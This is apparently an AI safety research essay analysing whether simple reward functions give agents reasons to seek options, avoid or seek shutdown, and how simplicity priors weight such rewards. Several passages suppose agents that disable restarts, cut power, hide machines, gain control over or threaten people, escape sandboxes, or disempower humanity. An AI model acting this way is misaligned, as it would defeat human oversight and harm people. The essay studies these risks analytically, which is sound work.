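It also treats all rearrangements equally, which a simplicity prior does not. Turner argued in a discussion of the result that such a prior would change the numbers but not the overall conclusion. His reason was that short programs can make many different actions optimal. An example is a function that gives 1 if the agent takes a certain action at a certain time after a certain history, and 0 otherwise, and one can write such a program for any action and any time. (This is separate from a disputed argument about how many bits it takes to rearrange a reward function.)

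That is true, but these programs differ in length. One that mentions a particular history has to describe it, which takes more bits as the history gets longer. A program that rewards a single action also leaves the rest of the behaviour open. To make one irregular sequence of actions the only optimal one, a program must in effect store the whole sequence, whereas "always take action 1" takes very few bits. The individual behaviours with the most weight are therefore regular ones, such as repeating an action or alternating between two.

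Whether these rewards favour having options still depends on the details. Under the reward "1 for taking action 2 on the fifth move, otherwise 0", the agent is indifferent between X and H if actions taken in X count. If they don't, the agent has to stay running until the fifth move to earn the reward, and after that it has no further reason to avoid shutdown.

### Restricting goals to states

One could avoid this by requiring that goals concern states of the world, or outcomes, rather than actions or histories. This idea has some merit. Coherence arguments often use the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap a cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to get its cherry back. The agent has made a mistake if it cares only about the final state, since it has the same cherry and three fewer pennies, but if it cares about its history, it may have wanted those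 trades. Several of Shah's critics said that proponents of these arguments obviously had states in mind, since otherwise the examples would show nothing.

In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace describes how preferences over whole histories can account for behavior that looks pointless. An airline could claim to have extracted money from a passenger who paid to end up back where they started, but the passenger wanted the trip. Grace suggests that the twitching agent might always be like this, with refined tastes in "whole delicate histories".

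Leike's co-author noted that no one could build an agent with an effectively random policy over histories, because it would need a lookup table larger than the physical universe. A real agent must therefore treat many histories alike, which is close to caring about states. This is a good objection to the agent with the random list, but, as Shah replied, it doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which treats all histories alike and needs no table.

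Shah replies that restricting utility functions to states needs a reason. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, which need not be states. Shah adds that utility functions over momentary states can't express everything people care about. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot will not accept a helicopter ride to the top, though both leave them on the summit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also doesn't limit goals to states. It represents goals as preferences between probability distributions over histories of observations and actions, and the environment determines which histories are possible. Under that definition, "always take action 1" is a valid goal.

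The restriction is also easy to get around, because a state can include a record of the past. Suppose each state in the four-ending example records the agent's last action. X, A, B and C then each become three states, one for each action. The agent can stay in any version of an ending by repeating the corresponding action. A fixed-action reward is now a reward for states, and it gives 1 in one version of each ending.

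The orbit theorem covers this enlarged problem but doesn't give the agent a reason to go to H. If we hold the rewards of the start and of H fixed and rearrange the other twelve, there are 495 ways to place the four 1s. Under average reward, 126 of these strictly favour H, none strictly favours X, and the other 369, including the original fixed-action reward, are ties.

Excluding fixed-action rewards would therefore require defining states to leave out the agent's own past actions. Shah doubted that "world states" would be enough for the argument unless they were coarse enough to include only the features humans care about. Restricting states this way is a substantive assumption about the agent, and the argument from simple goals to option-seeking depends heavily on it. Evidence about how people design or train agents can be used to defend the assumption. Shah wholeheartedly agreed that no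 one would build an agent that only twitches, but added that this is a fact about the people who build agents and doesn't follow from intelligence or coherence.

### Short descriptions and goals

In his 2020 essay "Goals and short descriptions", Michele Campolo proposed that a goal-directed policy has a short description compared with a table listing an action for every observation. For example, a reward for reaching the exit of a maze gives a short rule that produces a successful policy in a maze of any size, while the table needs a new entry for every square.

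Shah agreed that this is one aspect of having a goal but said it isn't sufficient. The policy of always choosing action A is extremely simple, and it extends to a maze of any size without new entries, yet he wouldn't call it goal-directed. His earlier post said that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function must be relatively simple and simple ones seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. The "usually" matters, because a function that gives 1 for action A and 0 otherwise is about as simple as an explicit utility function can be, and it rewards always choosing A.

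Campolo accepted the counterexample. He wrote that the agent isn't goal-directed mainly because it does nothing to make sure it can still take action A if something goes wrong. Another commenter suggested that the problem might be "locality", since the agent's goal concerns only its own output, and Campolo agreed that this was a useful distinction here.

Campolo's main reason applies to the policy but not necessarily to the reward. In the four-ending example with γ = 0.9 and no reward after shutdown, the policy "always take action 1" leads straight to X. An agent that maximises the reward for action 1 starts with action 2 or 3, reaches H, and then repeats action 1. This agent's goal is just as simple and local, but the agent protects its ability to keep taking the action.

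## Rewards for entering or staying in a shutdown state

A shutdown reward is given only for shutdown, either per step or per entry. A per-step reward gives 1 for every step the agent spends in the shutdown state X, so it depends only on the current state. A per-entry reward gives 1 each time the agent moves into X from another state, and nothing for staying there. It depends on the action as well as the current state, because it has to distinguish entering X from staying in it.

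In the four-ending example with γ = 0.9, going to X is worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 under the per-step reward and 1 under the per-entry reward. Going to H is worth 0 under both, so a discounting agent shuts down either way. An agent that maximises average reward has a reason to shut down only under the per-step reward, which averages 1 in X. The per-entry reward is received at most once, so it averages 0 under every policy and is trivial here.

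### An exception in its own orbit

A corollary by Turner and colleagues implies that, for most reward functions in each orbit, an agent that maximises average reward does best by avoiding shutdown, if ties count. In Pac-Man, for example, when a ghost catches the player, the game goes to a "game over" screen that never changes, while staying alive leaves the agent thousands of other states where it could settle.

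The per-step shutdown reward is an exception to this tendency. In the four-ending example, three members of its orbit favour H, and the shutdown reward itself is the only one that favours X. An agent with this reward goes to X no matter how many endings lie beyond H.

The exception also affects the measure of power. If we know that the agent's reward is 1 in X and 0 elsewhere, X has a POWER of 1 and H has a POWER of 0. The terminal state gets the highest possible POWER, an oddity Turner and colleagues point out themselves, so an agent that shuts itself down is seeking power by this measure.

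### If someone can restart the agent

The corollary about shutdown assumes that the agent can never leave X, but people can usually switch a machine back on. Suppose that they restart a shut-down agent with probability p at each step, and that it shuts itself down again one step later. On average it spends 1/p steps off and then one step on, so the share of time it spends shut down is

(1/p)/(1/p + 1) = 1/(1 + p).

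For p = 0.5, this share is 2/3. If the agent disables the restart before shutting down, the share rises to 1. An agent that maximises average reward would spend any finite number of steps disabling it, because the delay doesn't affect the average. It might cut the power supply, hide the machine or gain control over the people who would restart it. An agent rewarded only for being off can therefore have a reason to stay on and gain options first.

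Discounting limits how long it will spend. Let V be the value of being in X with the restart still working. The agent gets 1 for the current step, and after a restart it spends one unrewarded step running before it is back in X, so

V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V + γ²pV, which gives V = 1/((1 − γ)(1 + γp)).

Shutting down at once is worth γV. Spending n steps to disable the restart and then shutting down is worth γⁿ⁺¹/(1 − γ). The precaution is therefore worth taking if

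γⁿ(1 + γp) > 1.

For p = 0.5, this allows up to 3 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 40 steps at γ = 0.99. For p = 0.01, even one step is too many at γ = 0.99.

The per-entry reward has the opposite effect. The agent enters X once per cycle, so it earns p/(1 + p) per step on average. Disabling the restart would reduce this to 0, and making the restart more reliable would increase it.

| Restart probability p | Share of time shut down | Entries per step |
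|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent rewarded each time it shuts down would, if it could, build a device to switch it back on after one step. It would also want a reliable power supply and protection from permanent shutdown, like agents with more ordinary goals. In a footnote to *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) warn that training an agent to want shutdown might accidentally teach it to maximise the number of times it shuts down, and that such an agent may be particularly likely to take extreme precautions.

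A reader of an online draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* described both cases informally. An agent might take control of its on and off switches and alternate between them forever, or it might destroy itself so thoroughly that nobody could switch it on again. The reader added that an agent that cares only about shutting down once might arrange to be switched on again "and then do whatever". After its first shutdown, such an agent has a trivial reward, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

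### When a shutdown reward is neutral about options

A reward for each step spent shut down gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid extra options if shutdown is certain, immediate and irreversible. The agent can then earn the maximum reward from the next step onwards, so no extra ability, resource or reachable state could increase its total. It still chooses X over H, but adding or removing endings beyond H makes no difference to it.

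If an attempt to shut down might fail, the agent may have a reason to prepare, especially if failure is permanent. Suppose an attempt works with probability 0.9 and a failure permanently locks the agent out of X. At γ = 0.99, the agent would spend up to 10 steps making the attempt certain to work. If it can simply try again after a failure, the risk reduces its expected discounted reward by only about 0.1 per cent, less than the 1 per cent it would lose by spending one step on preparation.

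It matters whether the agent can shut down immediately, because the route to shutdown may run through states with many options. If we swap the positions of X and B in the four-ending example, action 1 at the start leads to B, and the agent can reach X only through H. The same reward, "1 in X, otherwise 0", now makes going to H the only optimal choice. In a larger environment, the agent might need money, information or someone's trust to reach the off switch, and it would have to keep running until it got them.

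Assuming that shutdown is irreversible rules out a restart. If a restart is possible, an agent that maximises average reward gains from disabling it, however small its probability. If disabling it takes one step, a discounting agent gains only when the probability of a restart at each step is greater than (1 − γ)/γ², which is about 12 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 1 per cent at γ = 0.99.

These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. An agent that gives every possible event some positive probability will never consider shutdown certain or irreversible. As with the goal about the Moon, an agent outside a small formal model can usually meet the conditions only approximately. How much this matters depends on how patient the agent is and how much effort precautions take.

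### Constant rewards when an episode can end

A constant reward also stops being neutral if shutdown ends the rewards. Suppose the agent gets c for every step it runs and nothing afterwards. If it runs forever, it gets c/(1 − γ). If it shuts down after the first step, it gets c. The difference is γc/(1 − γ), so a positive c favors running and a negative c favors shutdown.

| Reward per running step | Total if it runs forever (γ = 0.9) | Total if it stops after one step | Better choice |
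|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | keep running |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| −1 | −10 | −1 | stop |

The conclusions are the same under average reward, since the agent averages c if it keeps running and 0 if it stops. Designers use a negative c when they give an agent a small penalty per step so that it leaves a maze quickly.

This happens because the end of the episode is in effect a state worth 0. A reward of −1 for every running step and 0 in X is the per-step shutdown reward with 1 subtracted everywhere. The subtraction changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the two rewards rank policies identically. Similarly, a reward of 1 for every running step is equivalent to a penalty of 1 in X. "Always 1" therefore makes H strictly better than X in the four-ending example, though the agent is indifferent between A, B and C. If those endings carried different risks of accidental shutdown,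 the agent would prefer the safer ones, and anything that lowered the risk would be useful to it.

Whether ending an episode is worth 0 depends on what follows it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites experiments by Burda and colleagues in which curiosity-driven agents avoided dying in games even when death only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become too familiar to earn them much curiosity reward.

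### Death in universal agents

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find the same dependence on sign in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every computable one, weights each by a simplicity prior over environments (not over the agent's goals) and maximises expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, and Martin and colleagues caution that the agents people build may behave differently.

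At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probabilities that AIXI's models assign to the possible percepts can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output and no general method can identify them all in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the only two possible percepts, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions.

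They prove that every policy has the same value in such an environment as in one where the agent enters an absorbing death state with a reward of 0, because steps after death add nothing to the expected total in either case. They then consider an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a nonzero value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available.

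Shifting rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0] can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Adding a constant to all rewards normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here death's implicit reward stays at 0 while the others shift. If the designer includes an explicit death state and shifts its reward too, the effect disappears.

A smaller shift has an intermediate effect. In the four-ending example, suppose X is death, with reward 0, and the rewards of A, B and C are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We then subtract d from every reward except death's. Under average reward, the agent goes to H if at least one of the three endings originally had a reward above d, which has probability 1 − d³. This is 1 when d is 0, 7/8 when d is 0.5 and 0 when d is 1. With more endings beyond H, the probability at d = 0.5 would be closer to 1. So unless the shift makes all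 the non-death rewards negative, the agent can still benefit from having more options.

A further complication is that AIXI lowers its estimate of the risk of death as it survives. If one possible environment gives it a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, and another is identical except that it cannot die, each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 20 steps, those odds have fallen to about 12 per cent of their original value. Only the agent's death could count against the safe environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk along the path it actually follows tends to 0 regardless of the true risk. It may still believe that actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted to die and kept surviving its attempts would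 lose confidence in that method and have more reason to look for another.

### Shutdown-seeking AI

Martin and colleagues suggest that designing an agent to want its own destruction could work as a safety measure, because once it was competent enough, it might destroy itself instead of improving itself further. They add that such an agent would itself be a risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a serious design problem.

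Goldstein and Robinson develop this idea by proposing AI systems whose only final goal is shutdown. Designers would make such a system useful by putting obstacles between it and shutdown, then removing them once it has done some work. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The system would work in exchange for access unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and shut down, alerting people to its new ability.

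Goldstein and Robinson argue that this goal avoids a problem they call entrenchment. An agent that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips may make a million, be 99.999 per cent confident that it has succeeded, and still use resources to raise that figure. An agent that has shut down cannot keep checking. It is also hard for a running agent to believe falsely that it has shut down, since its thinking shows that it still exists. Any extreme precautions would have to come before the agent shuts down.

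This argument shows that the agent has no reason to make sure that shutdown has happened, but it may still have reason to make sure that shutdown lasts. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. They suggest that an agent seeking temporary shutdown might set up cyber defences to protect itself while it is off, especially if it has another goal to return to, and that an agent seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. The restart calculation gives an agent seeking permanent shutdown a different reason to take precautions, because people who can switch it back on threaten its goal.

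*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks to shut down immediately as fairly safe but not very useful. The obstacles in Goldstein and Robinson's proposal make such an agent useful by delaying shutdown and making it uncertain. However, immediate and certain shutdown are two of the conditions for the agent to be neutral about options. Conitzer notes that the agent may gain power while it is unable to shut itself down, possibly in order to shut itself down.

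Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking agent might want dangerous abilities, but reply that most other goals would also make these abilities useful, and that this agent would use them only to shut down. They recommend making obedience the easiest route to shutdown, so that only a large leap in ability would let the agent bypass its task. Their reply is reasonable for someone choosing between designs, but it gives up the claim that the goal gives the agent no reason to seek power, and it relies on the agent stopping once it has enough power to shut down.

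They also consider an agent that might disempower humanity before trying to shut down, because a failed shutdown attempt could prevent it from ever trying again. They reply that people might block the takeover, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. Suppose a direct attempt works with probability 0.95, and gaining control first works with probability 0.5 and then guarantees shutdown. If failure is final in both cases, the direct attempt is better. The reply is weaker for an agent that could gain control with probability 0.99.

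Following a reviewer's suggestion, Goldstein and Robinson add that people who noticed the agent seeking control could let it shut down. That would remove the need for a struggle, but it would also make threatening people a reliable way for the agent to get shut down. One commenter on the draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* compared two agents that threaten to blow up a building. People can respond to an agent that wants money for a staples factory by shutting it down, which it would rather avoid, but the same response gives a shutdown-seeking agent what it wants. The commenter also saw no strong reason for the shutdown-seeking agent to stop at threats if causing harm would get it shut down sooner. Another commenter argued that people should commit to complying immediately with any plausible threat, which would lose them the agent's work but give them a chance to improve the design.

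Goldstein and Robinson treat manipulation as a problem of designing the agent's surroundings. They suggest responding to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which keeps the agent running but with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. Misbehaving would then be a worse route to shutdown than doing the task. In their view, a decisive objection would have to show that no such design can work. That puts a heavy burden on critics, since a design could be possible in principle but still very hard to find before an agent exploits a mistake.

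Conitzer sets out what would have to go right. He proposes a weak inner sandbox (a restricted computing environment), with a shutdown button just outside it, and a much stronger outer sandbox around both. Any dangerous ability should make it easy to escape the inner one. His informal proof of safety needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to reach the button.
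- Developers test an agent between those two levels before building a more powerful one.
- That agent immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger agents.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and presents the proof to show how hard it is to make the setup foolproof. The exact goal also matters, because an agent whose goal is to have the button pressed might find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose goal is to be off might choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down.

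Even that goal could go wrong if the designers also reward progress towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns reward for steps towards shutdown and may therefore stay on to keep earning it. Suppose pressing the button gives a single reward of 1 and standing next to it gives 0.02 per step. At γ = 0.99, standing there forever is worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the agent never presses the button. A potential-based shaping term would avoid this, because the agent couldn't increase its total by waiting.

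### Preventing and causing shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. A shutdown-seeking agent fails the second requirement because it tries to cause the press. Thornley proves three theorems about when agents will try to prevent or cause the press.

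In the first theorem, the agent chooses between Prevent, Leave and Cause, which it believes lead to someone pressing the button with probabilities f < g < h, respectively. It reliably chooses Cause if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button, and Prevent if it prefers the other outcome. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it thinks at least one step ahead. The agent must also prefer a higher chance of a better outcome, be indifferent to interference as such, and not care how probability is divided between outcomes it considers equally good.

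An agent with a per-step shutdown reward meets the condition for choosing Cause if shutdown is permanent. It would interfere even to raise the probability of a press from 0.50 to 0.51, if interfering had no other effect on its reward. The theorem does not determine what an agent does if it is indifferent between the two outcomes, such as one that gets 0 whether it is running or not.

Thornley's second theorem shows how rare such indifference would be in a useful agent. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. It can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. The theorem assumes that the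 agent can compare any two options, and Thornley is investigating whether dropping that assumption would help. An agent that puts shutdown first and uses facts only to break ties would prefer the short run in all 36 pairs.

The third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to give up some reward now for more later will, in some cases, also give up reward now to prevent or cause shutdown later. In Thornley's example, an agent gives up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second, where it can discover 101. Similarly, an agent that loses 1 for every running step and doesn't discount would accept an extra loss of up to 10 to shut down ten steps sooner. More patient agents will give up more reward, which is also why the restart calculation allows 40 steps of precautions at γ = 0.99 but only 3 at γ = 0.9.

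Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button might help, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident it had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more sceptical that shutdown resistance is a reason to worry about existential risk, and argues that the assumptions behind this inference need further defence. Thornley's theorems do depend on assumptions about an agent's preferences, from which they derive what it will do. For an agent with a shutdown reward, we know the preference by definition, but how much power it would seek still depends on how hard it is to shut down and stay off.

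## How much weight a simplicity prior gives these rewards

A short description guarantees a reward function some weight under a simplicity prior. If a program of l bits computes the reward function, the function's description length K is at most l, so 2^−K is at least 2^−l. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 can only raise them, so the prior weight is at least 2^−l. For example, if "always 0" takes 10 bits in some language, it gets at least 1/1,024 of the total. Adding states to the environment doesn't lower this minimum, as long as the program stays the same length.

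Another version of the prior counts every program p that computes the function, not just the shortest, by summing 2^−|p|, where |p| is the program's length in bits. The sum is the probability that a program written by tossing coins computes the function. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) call this algorithmic probability in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, and cite a theorem by Levin that it differs from 2^−K by at most a constant factor. The lower bound holds here too, because the l-bit program contributes one term to the sum.

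No matching upper bound holds for every language. If a translator between two languages takes c bits, switching languages can change an unscaled weight by a factor of up to 2^c. Soler-Toscano and colleagues note that c can be arbitrarily large in practice.

Constant rewards could get almost any share of the weight, depending on the language. In one language, the single bit 0 could be a complete program for "always 0", and every other program could be a 1 followed by a program in some ordinary language. Constants would then get at least half of the weight. In another language, ordinary programs would have to follow 1,000 zeros, and any string with a 1 among its first 1,000 bits would mean "1 in A, otherwise 0". That language could still express every computable reward function, but it would give constants at most about 2^−1000 of the weight.

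Nobody would choose these two languages, but sensible languages also differ in what they make simple. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, write that there is "no such thing as a canonical universal Turing machine", and that a language like Lisp would favour things that lists describe compactly, while one like Prolog would favour logical rules. So the percentage of simple goals that are degenerate is undefined until someone picks a language.

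### A complete code for the four-ending example

We can work out the answer exactly for a very small language. Each row of the following table describes one kind of code word.

| Code word | Reward function | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | always 0 | 1/4 | 16/64 |
| 01, then 0, 10 or 11 | 1 for taking action 1, 2 or 3 | 1/8, 1/16, 1/16 | 16/64 |
| 10, then two bits | 1 in one of X, A, B and C | 1/16 | 16/64 |
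| 11, then four bits | 0 or 1 in each of X, A, B and C, as the bits specify | 1/64 | 16/64 |

The start and H give no reward, except under a fixed-action reward, which rewards the chosen action there too. No code word is the beginning of another, and the weights add up to exactly 1, so they need no scaling.

Suppose the agent maximises average reward and its actions still count in X. Constants and fixed-action rewards then make it indifferent between H and X. A reward for one ending favours H in three cases out of four. The sixteen tables in the last line are the 0-or-1 rewards from the discussion of ties. In sixty-fourths of the total weight:

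| Kind of reward | Indifferent | H strictly better | X strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed action | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| One ending | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Table | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 19 | 5 |

Rewards that rank H above X have almost four times the weight of those that rank X above H. But the two groups together make up only 37.5 per cent of the total weight, and those that rank H higher make up less than 30 per cent.

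Some reward functions have two code words, and the totals include both. For example, "1 in X, otherwise 0" is both 1000 and 111000. Keeping only the shortest code word for each function removes five of the tables. H then has 16/59 (27 per cent) of the remaining weight and X has 4/59 (7 per cent), so this choice makes little difference.

Adding endings beyond H raises H's share of the weight less than the orbit theorem might suggest. If there were fifteen, which the agent could reach through further hubs, naming an ending would take four bits and a table would take sixteen. H would have about 36 per cent of the weight and X about 1.6 per cent. The indifferent share would still be exactly 40/64, because constants and fixed-action rewards keep their half of the weight and half of all tables are ties however many endings there are. H can therefore never get more than 24/64, or 37.5 per cent,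 whereas its share would approach 1 under independent continuous rewards.

### Removing one class at a time

H's share rises when we exclude some of the other rewards and rescale the rest. The exclusions below are cumulative, and each would need its own justification.

| Excluded so far | Weight left | Favours H | Favours X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64/64 | 19/64 (30%) | 5/64 (8%) |
| Rewards that are constant in effect | 46/64 | 19/46 (41%) | 5/46 (11%) |
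| Fixed-action rewards as well | 30/64 | 19/30 (63%) | 5/30 (17%) |
| All other indifferent rewards as well | 24/64 | 19/24 (79%) | 5/24 (21%) |
| Shutdown rewards as well | 19/64 | 19/19 (100%) | 0 |

The first exclusion removes the code word 00 and the tables 0000 and 1111, which give every ending the same reward. H still lacks a majority until fixed-action rewards are also excluded, so the claim that "most" simple rewards favour H depends on excluding those rewards or treating their ties in a particular way.

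The third exclusion goes beyond degenerate rewards because it removes the six tables that tie at the first move without being trivial, such as "1 in X and A, otherwise 0". If we keep them and exclude only the three degenerate kinds, H has 19/25 (76 per cent) of the weight and the rest is indifferent.

The 100 per cent in the last row is true by stipulation, because the only rewards in this code that strictly favour X are shutdown rewards, and the row excludes them. This would not hold in a code with more reward levels. If the table could give each ending 0, 1 or 2, nine of the 81 tables would strictly favour X. Six of these also prefer some of A, B and C to others, such as the one that gives 2 in X, 1 in A and 0 in B and C. An agent with that reward shuts down because it values A less than X, and calling this a shutdown reward would stretch the term to cover every reward that favours X.

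### Other codes and other scoring rules

The code above gives each ending a name of the same length. But shutdown may be easier to describe than the other endings, for example in a language with a short word for "off". Suppose we name X with the bit 0, A with 10, B with 110 and C with 111. Then "1 in X" has a weight of 8/64 instead of 4/64, and the rewards for A, B and C have weights of 4/64, 2/64 and 2/64. The totals of 19 and 5 become 15 and 9, so H's share of the rewards with a preference falls from 79 to 62.5 per cent.

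A code can even reverse the order. If 10 is the complete code word for "1 in X", rewards for A, B or C alone have to use the tables, so H has only the 7/64 from the tables, while X has 17/64. This code is valid and expresses the same reward functions as before. Someone who claims that simple rewards favour H over X therefore has to defend the language as well as the preference for short descriptions.

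The scoring rule also changes the figures, even when the weights stay the same. If the agent takes no actions after shutdown, all fixed-action rewards favour H under average reward, and H gets a majority. Discounting breaks many ties in favour of X, because the agent reaches X one step sooner than the other endings. The next table assumes that constants and state-based rewards still give reward in X.

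| Code and scoring | Indifferent | Favours H | Favours X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, average reward | 40/64 | 19/64 | 5/64 |
| Original code, average reward, no actions after shutdown | 24/64 | 35/64 | 5/64 |
| Original code, discounted reward | 17/64 | 27/64 | 20/64 |
| Original code, γ = 0.9, no actions after shutdown | 17/64 | 35/64 | 12/64 |
| Short name for X, average reward | 40/64 | 15/64 | 9/64 |
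| Separate code word for "1 in X", average reward | 40/64 | 7/64 | 17/64 |

Degenerate rewards get a large share of the weight in the worked code partly because the code has few other rewards to describe. In a realistic language, many more short programs would compete with them. There is no standard sample of reward-function programs, but researchers have measured how often random programs and random neural networks produce constants and other very simple outputs. None of these experiments studies agents' goals directly, so the relevance of each depends on how well its outputs stand in for rewards.

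### Outputs of small Turing machines

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. Soler-Toscano and colleagues estimated algorithmic probability from the 22^10 (about 26.6 trillion) machines with five states and two symbols. Each machine starts on a blank tape. If it halts, its output is the string of 0s and 1s on the stretch of tape it visited. They estimated a string's weight by its frequency among the outputs of the halting machines.

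They used symmetries to avoid running every machine and stopped each run after 500 steps. To see what this cutoff might miss, they ran 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500. The halting machines produced 99,608 different strings. The most frequent were:

| Output | Frequency of each string |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 17.50% |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | 9.96% |
| 000, 111 | 2.37% |
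| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 2.29% |
| 010, 101 | 2.20% |
| 0000, 1111 | 0.41% |
| 0001, 0111, 1000, 1110 | 0.34% |

A four-digit output can serve as a reward table for the four endings X, A, B and C. By our calculation from the published frequencies, constants make up at least 15.0 per cent of four-digit outputs, compared with 12.5 per cent if all sixteen strings were equally likely. For three digits, the figures are 25.9 and 25 per cent, and for two digits, constants have no advantage. The preference for constants thus grows with length, but it is still modest at four digits.

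The estimates treat each string and its complement (with 0s and 1s exchanged) as equally frequent, so X gets a reward of 0 in half of the four-digit outputs. H is strictly better in all of these except 0000, which has a share of at least 7.5 per cent. H is therefore strictly better in at most 42.5 per cent of cases, compared with 43.75 per cent if all tables were equally likely. The shutdown reward, 1000, has a share of at least 6.3 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent if all tables were equally likely. A prior based on these machines would give almost the same results as weighting the sixteen tables equally.

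The answer is very different if we don't fix the length. Over 60 per cent of all outputs repeat a single digit, but 35 percentage points of this come from the strings "0" and "1", which have only one digit and so can't vary. They would correspond to an environment with only one ending, where every reward is trivial. A figure for the weight of constants is therefore meaningless without the number of states the rewards cover.

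Soler-Toscano and colleagues also compared these estimates with earlier ones from four-state machines, which produced 1,832 strings. The two rankings agree closely, which they take as evidence that the method is robust. However, the estimated complexity of a string can differ by up to 5.0 bits, or a factor of 32 in weight. Among the most frequent quarter of strings, the largest difference is 2.8 bits, or a factor of 7. These differences arise mostly because the two sets of machines weight string lengths differently, so comparisons between strings of the same length should be more reliable. Still, four-state and five-state machines are about as similar as two reference languages could be, and a factor of 7 is enough to change a weight of 5 per cent to 35 per cent.

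These machines receive no input and write out a list of rewards, whereas a program for a reward function reads a state and calculates its reward. The machines are therefore a poor guide to fixed-action rewards, whose short programs work for any number of states.

### Random neural networks

A neural network does take an input, so it resembles a reward function more closely. Its parameters are numbers that determine how it combines its inputs into an output. Suppose seven binary inputs describe a state, or a state and an action, and one binary output is the reward. The network then assigns a reward of 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible combinations of inputs. There are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible assignments, and choosing the parameters at random gives a probability distribution over them.

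In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network of this size with two hidden layers of 40 units each. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of its parameters and counted how often each function appeared. The frequent functions were all simple, as measured by how much a standard compression method shortens each function's list of 128 outputs.

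They found that frequency closely follows Zipf's law, according to which the function in rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r. Their formula has no adjustable parameters:

P(r) = 1/(r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(88.7r).

The rank formula puts the most frequent function at about 1.1 per cent, far more than one in 3.4 × 10^38 but much less than the 25 per cent that the worked code gives to "always 0". Because the formula uses only rank, it doesn't identify which function comes first. The 1.1 per cent is therefore an approximate ceiling for any single constant function in this network, not a measurement of one.

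*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) gives exact probabilities for a simpler network, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. For a perceptron with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, the paper proves that the number of input combinations with output 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. With seven inputs, each number from 0 to 127 has a probability of 1/128.

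The perceptron always outputs 0 exactly when none of its weights is positive. With seven weights, the probability of this is (1/2)^7 = 1/128, or 0.78 per cent. The probability that it always outputs 1 is zero, because the sum, and therefore the output, is 0 when all inputs are 0. The two constants are equivalent as rewards, but the perceptron can represent only one of them.

This result also gives figures for counterparts of the other degenerate rewards:

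- If one input records whether the agent took action k, a fixed-action reward copies that input and ignores the rest. By symmetry, each of the seven functions that copy one input has the same probability. Each outputs 1 for exactly 64 inputs, so together they have at most 1/128. A fixed-action reward therefore has a probability of at most 1/896, or 0.11 per cent.
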